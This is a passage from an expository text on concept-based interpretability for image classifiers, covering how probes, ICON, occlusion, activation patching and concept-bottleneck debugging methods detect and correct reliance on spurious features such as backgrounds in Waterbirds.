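Even an explanation of predictions can attribute a group's influence to a concept. Bewley and colleagues suggest applying their method to images by using visual concepts as features. Suppose a network predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water and ignores the bird. Water is behind 90% of birds with hooked bills and 10% of the others. The share of birds with hooked bills rises from 20% in the source to 60% in the target, so the share of "waterbird" predictions rises from 26% to 58%. If the tree splits the pictures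 by bill, the method attributes the entire 32-point increase to hooked bills, even though the network would make the same predictions if every bird had a straight bill.

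## Does the model use a concept that can be read from it?

A network that predicts "waterbird" from the background alone can still contain a clear signal for hooked bills. In the earlier linear example, hooked bills could be decoded from the network even though it did not rely on them at all.

Someone who thinks that concepts withstand a distribution shift would be reassured if the concept "hooked bill" could be read from the network's activations. A critic of concept scores would ask whether the network uses the concept. Someone who wants explanations broken down by group would ask for separate answers for birds on water and birds on land.

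### Information that the network ignores

Networks carry unused information because training puts little pressure on them to discard it early. Rane and colleagues measured this in networks trained on simulated images in which thirteen features had no bearing on the label. These features accounted for 72% to 84% of the variance due to known features two layers before the output, but only 1% to 2% in the output itself. A probe at the earlier layer would therefore find many concepts that are nearly absent from the output.

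*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) puts the point formally. A probe may read a property M from a model's activations even though

P(output | do(M = m₁)) = P(output | do(M = m₂)) for all values m₁ and m₂

Here do(M = m₁) means setting M to m₁ rather than observing that value. The paper also shows that a layer can carry information about a property even when no probe can read that property from it accurately. For instance, if a layer stores only the square of a number, a probe can recover the number's size but not its sign.

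How well probes can read a concept from a trained model doesn't always match how much the model uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide a picture into patches and keep a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' tokens changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

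In language models too, a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the probed property matters to the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites this result from Elazar and colleagues' 2021 work. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how they used a probe to find the directions that carried a property, removed them from the activations and measured the change in the model's performance.

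TCAV does measure how the output responds, but a concept vector that leans towards water can still credit hooked bills with the water's influence.

### How ICON divides the variance

Rane and colleagues trace these errors to the habit of analysing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome. It works as follows:

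1. For every picture in the audit set, gather all the annotated concepts, the outcome (the correct label) and the activations at one layer. Rescale each column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Use partial least squares, a statistical method for relating two tables, to find a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the neurons with the largest possible covariance. Subtract from each table what its own sum explains, then look for another pair in the remainder. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
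3. Calculate how much of the layer's variance the concepts explain through each pair.
4. Within each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights. The top concept gets all the variance it can explain, and each later concept gets only what it adds to those above it.
5. Add up each concept's shares over all the pairs, and report the rest of the variance as unexplained.

The list includes the outcome because the annotations never cover every feature. A tumour feature without its own label will usually correlate with the diagnosis, so the diagnosis can serve as a proxy for it.

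A small example shows the effect of the ranking. Suppose the layer consists of one number, the network's score for "waterbird", and the only two concepts are "water" and "hooked bill", with a correlation of 0.6 in the audit set. (Leaving out the outcome keeps the arithmetic short.) The network relies only on water:

score = 0.8 × water + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.36, so the score has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The score's correlation is 0.8 with water and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with hooked bills. The weights in partial least squares are proportional to these correlations, and the squared weights are 0.74 and 0.26. Water therefore ranks first and explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance. Hooked bills explain no additional variance, so ICON gives them 0% and reports 36% as unexplained. A probe that predicted "hooked bill" from the score would have an R², or share of variance explained,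 of 0.48² = 23%.

### When the network uses both concepts

Rane and colleagues describe their ranking rule as a convention suited to screening, since correlated concepts share variance that statistics alone cannot assign to either. The rule works well in the example because hooked bills play no part in the score. Now suppose that they do:

score = 0.6 × water + 0.4 × hooked bill + noise

With a noise variance of 0.2, four ways of dividing the variance give the following results for the two networks.

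| Rule | Water-only network: water | Water-only network: bill | Network using both: water | Network using both: bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept on its own | 64% | 23% | 70% | 57% |
| Only what the other concept cannot explain | 41% | 0% | 23% | 10% |
| Shared part split equally | 52% | 12% | 46% | 34% |
| ICON | 64% | 0% | 70% | 10% |

A change of one standard deviation in hooked bills moves the second network's score two-thirds as far as the same change in water, yet ICON makes water look seven times as important. The gap depends on how strongly the two concepts are correlated in the audit set. ICON would give hooked bills 22% if they were uncorrelated with water, but only 1.3% if the correlation were 0.95. An analyst could easily dismiss them in the second case, although the network had not changed.

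If both concepts had a coefficient of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.95, one would score 81% and the other 2%, and which one scored higher would depend on sampling error. ICON thus protects against crediting an unused concept, but it sometimes hides a used one. This is reasonable when someone wants a short list to investigate, but a low score is weak evidence that a shortcut is absent.

The protection also requires the list to include the right concepts. Without labels for water, ICON would give hooked bills 23% in the water-only network, just as the probe does. The analyst could tell from the large unexplained share that something was missing, but not that it was water.

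### Tests on simulated images and skin lesions

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on small images of coloured shapes, which they generated from their own causal model so that the correct answer was known. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the images. The others did not, although many correlated with one that did. The researchers could measure each concept's true share of the variance in each layer of a network by changing that concept in the generator. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 concepts and 500 images.

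As an unused concept's correlation with a real influence rose from 0 to 0.6, its importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 according to linear probes, and by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2 according to ICON. Such ratios can make a rise from almost nothing look large, so the overall error is also useful. On a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement, ICON's median error was 0.34 two layers before the output and 0.22 one layer before it, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. This comparison slightly favours ICON over probes and TCAV because the true values are shares of variance, while probe and TCAV scores are not.

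The design limits what the result shows about the network's reliance on concepts in two ways. First, a concept can explain much of an inner layer without affecting the prediction, so accuracy there concerns only what the layer encodes. The output layer is more direct evidence of reliance, and there an ordinary statistical measure, the variance that no other concept explains, had a slightly smaller error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). Second, the generator drew the real influences independently of each other, so the simulation tested how well ICON rejects concepts with no influence, but not whether it hides the weaker of two correlated concepts that the network uses.

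ICON needed less data than the ordinary measure. One layer before the output, its error levelled off at about 250 images, while the ordinary measure needed about 5,000 to do as well. This is a practical advantage because hospitals often have concept labels for only a few hundred patients.

In the skin-cancer experiment, Rane and colleagues trained a network on real photographs with no visible microscope lens. They then created an artificial shortcut by pasting the lens into a growing share of the melanoma photographs in the audit set, which raised the lens's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always gave the lens less than 1% of the total importance of the listed concepts and diagnoses, while the probe's figure rose to as much as 12%.

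A repeat of the test used a timestamp added to pictures that contained a lens. The network in this test had learned to use the lens but had never seen a timestamp. ICON's score again stayed below 1%. Ordinary TCAV's score varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets, and the score from a version based on the difference of means stayed near 9%.

A method that always gave artefacts a low score would pass both tests, so the researchers also checked that ICON could find a shortcut. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma pictures that contained the lens from 0% to 90%. ICON's score for the lens in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%, in step with the accuracy each network lost without the lens. Both a clean network and one with the shortcut encoded the lens in early layers, but in the clean network it faded before the output, as one would expect of a concept that is decodable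 but unused.

However, the correct answer for the clean network is an assumption. A network trained on pictures without a microscope lens could not have learned to associate the lens with melanoma, but a dark ring around the picture could still change its output. Pasting the lens into a set of pictures and comparing the clean network's predictions before and after would test this directly.

The percentages also cover only the part of the variance that the concepts and diagnoses explain. In the hidden layers, ICON left about 80% or more unexplained. It assumes that activations rise or fall in proportion to a concept, so any other relationship is left unexplained. If a network scored a bird highly for either a very short or a very long bill, bill length might matter a great deal and still get a share near zero. The unexplained part also includes the effects of concepts missing from the list,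 and ICON cannot separate the two.

### Sex and age in brain scans

Rane and colleagues then turned to questions without a known answer. They trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to ICON, sex explained more of the final output than any other concept, and binge drinking explained almost nothing more once sex was accounted for. The probe also ranked sex highly, but gave weight to several health measures too, including body mass index.

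When the researchers trained a new network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell from the original network's 60.0% to 53.3%, a loss of two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Sex alone could explain the original accuracy. The correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23, so with near-equal numbers of men and women and of drinkers and controls, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time.

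This is good evidence, but it comes from a second network trained on different data. It shows how little the scans helped to identify drinkers once sex was no longer informative. A more direct test would be to measure how well the original network separates drinkers from controls among men, and then among women. A network that relied only on sex should score near 50% in each group.

A second network predicted people's ages from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the output to age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status next after age, then sex. Employment is closely related to age, so an accurate age prediction will carry information about employment whatever features the network uses.

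The researchers ran two checks on eight concepts that either method had ranked highly:

- They compared the network's error in two groups with the same ages, one with the usual correlation between the concept and age and one without it. They could do this for six concepts. The average error changed by at most 0.07 years, and none of the changes was statistically significant.
- They removed from both the prediction and the concept whatever age and the other seven concepts could predict, and asked whether the remainders were still related. Three concepts passed this more sensitive test: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. These were ICON's top three after age.

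The agreement between the two methods is impressive but slightly fragile. Blood pressure, which both methods ranked fifth, narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.00625, with a p-value of 0.0065. The first check could not cover employment status, which the probe ranked highest, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and recommend testing the concepts it finds. Analysing existing pictures can suggest that a network relies on a concept, but measuring that reliance requires changing the concept.

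### Hiding a concept

Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, compare a network trained with a visual shortcut to one trained without it. They automatically find recurring visual patterns in the first network and test which of them predict the label. These patterns lose their predictive value when the shortcut no longer holds in the data. They also find the same patterns in the second network, still distinct and tied to the same parts of the picture.

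When the researchers restore the shortcut in the data, this second network's internal patterns correlate with the label again, even though the network hasn't changed. This strongly supports critics of concept scores. An analyst who judged the network by how well its internal patterns predicted the label would attribute to it a correlation that is in the pictures. To test reliance on the shortcut, Gröbner and colleagues weaken the regions that carry it, and report that this changes how much the predictions depend on it.

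*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to networks whose internal activations are unavailable. To test how far a classifier uses smiling to recognise men, the method uses a separate vision-language model to find the 50 pictures that best match a description of a smiling person. It splits each picture into patches and hides those that match the concept unusually well, for instance by blurring them or filling them with black. The picture's score is the resulting drop in the predicted probability of "male". The overall score is the average picture score divided by the standard deviation.

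Tokas and colleagues compared the resulting concept rankings with those from a reference test, in which they blacked out each concept using its outline. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Pictures | Network | Hide and Seek | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | ResNet-18 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Celebrity faces | Vision transformer | 0.51 | 0.21 |
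| Celebrity faces | ConvNeXt | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Objects and scenes | ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Objects and scenes | Vision transformer | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Objects and scenes | ConvNeXt | 0.26 | 0.12 |

TCAV's near-zero figures on everyday scenes are a poor result for a method that many people use to measure importance. But the reference test also hides concepts, which gives Hide and Seek an advantage, as Tokas and colleagues acknowledge. Correlations of around 0.3 on scenes are modest for two such similar procedures, which suggests that the result depends quite heavily on which patches one hides and how.

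Hiding the region that contains a concept also hides everything else there. A patch over a beard covers the jaw, and a classifier might use the shape of the jaw to recognise men. Any drop in probability from hiding the jaw would then count towards "beard", so the concept score would partly reflect sex. This method can't hide sex, age or lighting directly, because they have no particular location in a picture.

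The method is more reliable with separate objects. Tokas and colleagues tested ten captioning models on pictures of people with everyday objects, measuring whether hiding an object shifted a caption between words such as "he" and words such as "she". A tie was among the 20 most male-leaning of 79 objects in nine of the ten models, and a toaster in eight. A cake was among the 20 most female-leaning in seven. The person in the picture stays the same, so the tie's score can't be due merely to the fact that most people with ties in the data are men. Some of the less consistent findings, such as a hair dryer in six models, could be luck. Random rankings would put one or two of the 79 objects on the male list in at least six models, and as many on the female list.

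### The place and depth of an intervention

*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) examines what happens to a visual cue after it enters a network. On Waterbirds, it pairs each picture with a copy that shows the same bird without its original background. The difference between the network's scores for the two pictures measures how much the network relies on the background. Researchers can make these copies cleanly because Waterbirds pictures are composites.

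Wang and Lu then run both pictures through the network. At one layer, they take the activations at the background's location in the original picture and replace them with the activations from the copy. They repeat this separately at every layer and calculate how much of the background's effect each replacement removes:

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score for the copy)

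Suppose the network's score for "waterbird" is 5 on the original picture and 1 on the copy. If replacing the background's activations at some layer lowers the score to 1.8, then W = (5 − 1.8) / (5 − 1) = 0.8, so the replacement removes 80% of the effect. If the score stays at 5, W is 0.

W was high in early layers. It later dropped and stayed low in 91% of the Waterbirds pictures for a convolutional network and 93% for a vision transformer. The drop typically came around 60% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu also measured how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the background's location. In most pictures this share fell before W did, so information about the background had spread elsewhere while changing the original location could still undo the background's effect.

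These percentages cover only pictures in which the background had a clear effect, because Wang and Lu excluded the others. Some drop is also unavoidable, because vision transformers often compute their answer from a single summary token. Once that token has collected the relevant information, changing the background tokens can't affect the answer. The drop's early timing is more informative than the drop itself.

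It also shows how a test of reliance can mislead. An analyst who replaced the background's activations at a late layer would see almost no change and might conclude that the network ignored the background. Huang and Chang's inactive last-layer tokens could mislead in the same way. Changing the picture avoids the problem because the change passes through every layer.

### What would settle the question for one network

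For the bird classifier, the most convincing test would pair photographs with edited copies. An analyst could start with 100 photographs of birds on water and 100 of birds on land, and change only the shape of each bird's bill in the copies. People should check that the new bill looks right and that nothing else has changed. The analyst would then compare the network's scores within each pair and average the differences separately for water and land, since the effect of the bill may differ between them.

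She would also need a control, since editing an image leaves traces. Redrawing the bill in its original shape should barely change the score. If it changes the score more than that, part of the apparent effect comes from the editing.

A null result needs a margin of error. If the differences for the 100 birds on water have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of 0.03. An observed average of 0.01 would then be compatible with a true average from about −0.05 to 0.07. The analyst could say that the network relied little on bills in these pictures, but not that it didn't rely on them at all.

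A network can also use either of two concepts to make the same prediction. If it predicts "waterbird" when it detects either a hooked bill or webbed feet, changing the bill won't change the prediction for a bird whose webbed feet are visible. Editing the bill and the feet separately and then together would reveal this.

None of this works for a property like sex in a brain scan, because nobody can edit a scan to change only the person's sex. The available tests compare different people, as Rane and colleagues did with their matched groups. These tests can show that a network's errors or predictions vary with sex after allowing for age and other recorded differences, but they can't rule out that the network is responding to an unrecorded difference between men and women, such as head size.

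## Does removing a spurious concept repair the model?

Suppose an analyst finds that a concept bottleneck model predicts "waterbird" partly from a concept called "sea". Deleting the concept by setting its weight to zero takes seconds and needs no new data, but it often fails to repair the model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes two reasons. The remaining concepts may still carry information about the sea, or the model may have relied on the sea so heavily that it has little else to base its predictions on.

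### What happens after a deletion

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, give an example of a model that needs the deleted concept. They trained models to recognize airplanes, beds, cars, cows and keyboards in MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what appears together in them. Most beds in the training photographs appeared with a cat, while those in the test photographs appeared with a dog. One model was a linear bottleneck, which multiplies each concept's score by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers' own model replaces each weight with a curve, so that a concept's contribution can jump once its score passes a threshold and stay flat elsewhere.

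| | Linear, original | Linear, "cat" deleted | Curves, original | Curves, "cat" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on beds | 78% | 0% | 87% | 82% |
| Average over five classes | 90.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the cat. But before the deletion it recognised 78% of the test beds, which had dogs on them, so the "cat" score may also respond to dogs.

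Another likely cause is that a concept's score is rarely zero when the concept is absent, because these models measure how similar a picture is to a word. If "cat" has a weight of 10 and every picture of a bed scores at least 0.4 for it, deleting the concept lowers each picture's total for "bed" by at least 4 points. Without retraining, the model doesn't compensate for this loss. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20%, so an accuracy of 0% looks more like the result of a lowered total than of missing information.

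Across six such shifts, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear model and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the model with curves. But both models lost about six points when they were trained on tables with dogs and tested on tables with cats.

A second test, on Waterbirds, shows both problems in the same model. The model with curves used four bird concepts, such as "gull-like body" and "hooked seabird beak", and several others, such as "harbor", "lake" and "tree". Bénard and colleagues deleted the other concepts and, separately, retrained the model on the four bird concepts alone.

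| Group | Original | Other concepts deleted | Retrained on bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 58.0% | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 34.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 89.3% | 36.1% | 82.7% |

After the deletion, the model called most birds landbirds. Retraining corrected this, but the model still did twice as well on waterbirds shown on water as on those shown on land, even though every remaining concept described a bird. Since the backgrounds are pasted in, this is probably because the concept "gull-like body" scores higher against a sea background.

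The paper's figures for a linear model in the same test are hard to believe. It reports that after the background concepts were deleted, the model classified every bird on its usual background correctly and every other bird incorrectly, which is what a rule based only on the background would produce.

### How CBDebug uses the deleted concepts

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, treats the deleted concepts as information about what to correct. It works with bottlenecks that find or score their concepts without concept labels. They tested it on two. PIP-Net learns concepts as recurring patches of the training pictures, and a user sees examples of each. The post-hoc bottleneck uses CLIP, a vision-language model, to score how well a picture matches each item on a list of words. CBDebug has five steps:

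1. A person looks through the model's concepts and marks those that shouldn't matter for the task, such as "beach". The method deletes them.
2. The model's original scores for the marked concepts become labels for every training picture, so nobody has to sort the pictures into groups by hand.
3. Permutation weighting gives each picture a weight, chosen to break the link between the marked concepts and the class.
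4. The method adds marked concepts to pictures with low weights. For instance, it may paste patches of bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water, which keeps the label "waterbird".
5. The model trains again on the weighted pictures. In PIP-Net the whole network changes, but in the post-hoc bottleneck only the final layer does.

The weighting starts with a copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled among the pictures. In the copy, a picture's concept scores v have nothing to do with its class y. A classifier then learns to estimate η(y, v), the probability that a given pair of class and scores comes from the shuffled copy. The weight is

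u = η(y, v) / (1 − η(y, v))

With perfect estimates, this equals P(y)P(v) / P(y, v), which is how often a combination of class and concept would occur if the two were independent, divided by how often it does occur.

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and the bird type matches the background in 95% of pictures. Waterbirds on water then make up 47.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled copy. The classifier should give them η = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.475) = 0.345, so their weight is 0.25 / 0.475, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up only 2.5% of the real data but also 25% of the copy, so their weight is 10. Likewise, landbirds have a weight of about 0.53 on land and 10 on water. In a set of 1,000 pictures, the 475 waterbirds on water have a total weight of 250, as do the 25 waterbirds on land.

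Each rare picture counts 19 times as much as a common one, so a single mislabelled waterbird on land could do real damage. The altered pictures are meant to make training less dependent on those few examples. The chance of altering a picture is

((u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min))^γ

where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights, and γ is 2 in most of the experiments. In the example, the method would alter every common picture and leave every rare one alone.

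Real weights are less extreme, because the marked concepts measure the background imperfectly. One column of the table shows the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user's choices on Waterbirds. The column before it shows the weights that would make bird type and background independent, calculated here from the group sizes.

| Group | Training pictures | Weight for independence | CBDebug's average weight |
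|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

In the unweighted data, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds have land behind them. CBDebug's weights change these shares to about 88% and 39%, which shrinks the gap from 90 points to 49. The weighting alone therefore removes just under half of the link between bird and background.

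### Results with people and with a language model

Six computer science students marked the concepts, two for each trained model. In a second round, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo marked the concepts for the post-hoc bottleneck. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Cats and dogs" is a version of MetaShift in which the spurious cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, and "blond hair" uses the celebrity pictures, with sex as the group.

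| Model, data and source of feedback | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted and retrained | Reweighting only | Altered pictures only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds, students | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs, students | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc, Waterbirds, students | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 51.9% |
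| Post-hoc, cats and dogs, students | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 87.3% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Post-hoc, Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 61.9% | 32.9% | 58.3% |
| Post-hoc, cats and dogs, GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| Post-hoc, blond hair, GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 53.3% | 38.9% | 51.3% |

Deleting spurious concepts, with no other change, raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy slightly but lowered the post-hoc bottleneck model's in every row of the table. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts and the post-hoc model only 10 to 30, so the post-hoc model has fewer concepts left to use.

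Ordinary retraining after the deletion helped little in most rows, because the same shortcut still predicted the labels in the training data. In one post-hoc model, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" among the main concepts for landbirds. In another, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as a sign of a cat.

CBDebug improved on the original model in every row. It also improved on ProtoPDebug, an older debugging method that left PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy almost unchanged. But the results vary a lot; the 51.9% on Waterbirds, for example, has a standard deviation of 16.2 points over the six sessions. The best Waterbirds figure, 79.4%, is well below the roughly 90% that several methods reach on these data, though most of those methods use group labels and their networks are different. PIP-Net also reached 75.4% on Waterbirds with a method that uses no feedback about concepts, so the students'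 marks may have added only about four points.

Reweighting accounts for most of the gain in the post-hoc model on Waterbirds and blond hair. Reweighting alone did slightly better than reweighting with the altered pictures, though the differences are well within the uncertainty. Raising γ, which makes the method alter fewer pictures, didn't clearly change the result either. The altered pictures were more useful in PIP-Net on Waterbirds, where neither they nor reweighting alone got above 75.5%.

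On skin lesions, Enouen and Galhotra report that CBDebug raised the AUC from 39.3% to 58.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points. Guessing gives 50%, so the original model was worse than guessing, and the repaired one still isn't a usable diagnostic tool. Worst-group gains can also reduce accuracy elsewhere. On blond hair, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

It is less clear that the explanations improved. After CBDebug, the main concepts for dark hair no longer included "male face", but they were now "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". The list for blond hair included both "less visible roots" and "more visible roots". These scores probably don't measure what their names suggest, and some may still carry information about sex.

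People also disagree about which concepts to mark. Two students who examined the same PIP-Net model for Waterbirds agreed on 97.9% of its concepts, but they agreed on 51.4% for the post-hoc model. Marking concepts for skin lesions would require expertise, unlike spotting a beach in a bird classifier. CBDebug also applies one list of marked concepts to all classes, so it can't handle a concept that is spurious for one class and relevant to another.

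### Correcting a network along a concept vector

An ordinary network has no concept weights to set to zero, but an analyst can compute a concept vector for the confounder, the property whose influence she wants to remove, and use it to correct the network. Delzer and Bender tested two such methods.

P-ClArC adds a step inside the trained network that gives every picture the same position along the vector. If a is a picture's activations, w the confounder's vector scaled to length one, and z the average activations of pictures without the confounder, the step replaces a with

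a − (w·a)w + (w·z)w

This may need no retraining, but it affects every picture and every class, whether or not the confounder is present. RR-ClArC instead trains the network further, with a penalty on the square of ∇h(a)·w, the directional derivative that TCAV uses to measure a concept's influence.

Both methods need an accurate concept vector. In the invented network, a hooked bill moves the activations along u and water moves them along v. Suppose the network's score rises at rate 1 along each. Removing v eliminates the effect of water and leaves the effect of bills at 1. But if the analyst computes the vector for water from pictures in which water and hooked bills usually occur together, it may point along v + 0.8u. Removing that direction cuts the effect of a hooked bill, which is the useful signal, from 1 to 0.12 and changes the effect of water from 1 to −0.10. The penalty in RR-ClArC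 has the same weakness. With this vector, it is zero for a network whose score rises at rate 1 along u and falls at rate 0.8 along v, even though that network still responds to water. Delzer and Bender compute the vector within one class to prevent this.

They compared the two methods with three others, which need different kinds of labels:

| Method | What it does | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
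| P-ClArC | Removes the confounder's direction from the activations | Confounder labels for a representative sample, with both values in at least one class |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity along that direction | The same |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equally sized groups | Group labels for those pictures |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high losses | Group labels for all training and validation pictures |
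| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds edited pictures to the training data | No group labels, but a teacher who judges the edited pictures |

CFKD changes a picture just enough to change the network's prediction. If the prediction switches from "waterbird" to "landbird" when only the background has changed, the teacher labels the altered picture "waterbird" and CFKD adds it to the training data. The method can therefore create examples for a group that had none.

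Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation pictures, and a rare group made up 1% of each, or eight training pictures and two validation pictures. Under these conditions, the explanation-based methods (CFKD and the two that use concept vectors) generally did better than Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting. CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. This result deserves a little caution because Bender helped develop CFKD, and because a teacher who already knows the right answer provides far more information than eight labelled pictures.

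Having few group labels also makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If a group has only two validation pictures, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 70% on that group will classify both pictures correctly about half the time, and a change in the result for one picture shifts the average over four such groups by 12.5 points. An analyst who uses these figures to choose the layer or the strength of the penalty is largely choosing at random, and Delzer and Bender call this a serious practical obstacle. Labelling the groups automatically from heatmaps didn't solve the problem, because it worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

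### Training data without exceptions

If every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land, there are no pictures of mismatched birds and backgrounds to give more weight to. A network that uses only the background fits these data as well as one that uses only the bird.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that penalizing reliance on a spurious feature can make a model use the intended one instead. Like RR-ClArC, the method adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the network's output for responding to a chosen direction in the activations. The paper tests this with DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, on a version of Waterbirds where bird type and background always match in training, and reports worst-group accuracy at the ceiling under three ways of training. It reports the same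 for a confounded set of chest X-rays, where a sparse autoencoder was used to identify the spurious concept.

This is a strong result for a case where reweighting is impossible, though it comes from the method's developers. The result also depends on information that the confounded labels don't contain. A water vector computed from those labels alone would point equally along u and v, as in the earlier example. Penalizing that direction would leave only the difference between bill and water. If hooked bills also match the class perfectly, that difference is the same in every training picture, so the network would have nothing to learn from. The missing information has to come from other pictures, and DINOv2 had probably learned to separate birds from backgrounds before it saw any pictures from this training set.

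Under this penalty, water may still be decodable from the activations. Erasure tries to remove it from them, but may not remove all of it. Suppose two neurons each average zero on both backgrounds, but have the same sign when there is water and opposite signs when there is land. A linear probe can't detect the background, but the product of the two activations is positive for water and negative for land. Fel and colleagues found that information could survive in this form after they projected a concept out of the activations. P-ClArC uses the same kind of projection.

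### Training with an outline of the object

Some training methods specify which parts of an image the network should use. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested several of them on small pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the garment, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class in up to 95% of training pictures and was random in the test pictures.

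They compared two ways of using the garment's outline. The first changes the pictures, for example by also training the network on the garment with everything else hidden. The second adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's saliency map marks areas outside the outline.

Changing the pictures worked better, and training on the garment alone gave the clearest gains in accuracy, up to 4.8 points on average. It also made the network rely more on the garment. Penalising the saliency maps raised the share of importance inside the outline by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A map that highlights the right object is therefore weak evidence that the network has stopped using the shortcut. These gains are probably overestimates, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the test pictures with random shortcuts.

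The gains were largest for the coloured square and for backgrounds that closely matched the class, because hiding everything outside the garment removes both. They were smaller and less consistent for the colour cast, because it also covers the garment. Penalising an internal direction doesn't require an outline of the garment, so it could in principle work for a colour cast, provided the network represents the cast separately from the garment's own colour.

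## Can groups that nobody has named be found?

Most of the corrections described so far require someone to name the problem first. The students who used CBDebug had to recognise "beach" as irrelevant, and group-aware shift explanations need a list of groups in advance. But an engineer who receives a finished network for grading knee X-rays may not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

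### Signals that the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would alert such an engineer. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class.

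To check whether a network had learned the signal, the researchers added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the marked class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% of predictions switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. They therefore knew what a correct explanation should show.

The researchers tested saliency maps, TCAV and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. For the hand X-rays, the TCAV concepts were the planted signals and parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and finger joints. TCAV revealed the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes when these were among the concepts, but it had trouble detecting the blur even when the blur was included. Among the ordinary concepts alone, the researchers found no statistically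 significant difference between the spurious and normal networks. With so few concepts, the test could have missed a real difference, but the engineer would still have had no evidence to act on.

The linear example shows why this is likely to happen. With a balanced audit set, the score for hooked bills doesn't reflect the network's reliance on water, however strong that reliance is. Balancing the set makes the concept score accurate but also prevents it from revealing an unlisted group. ICON would at least show a large unexplained share, but it couldn't identify the cause.

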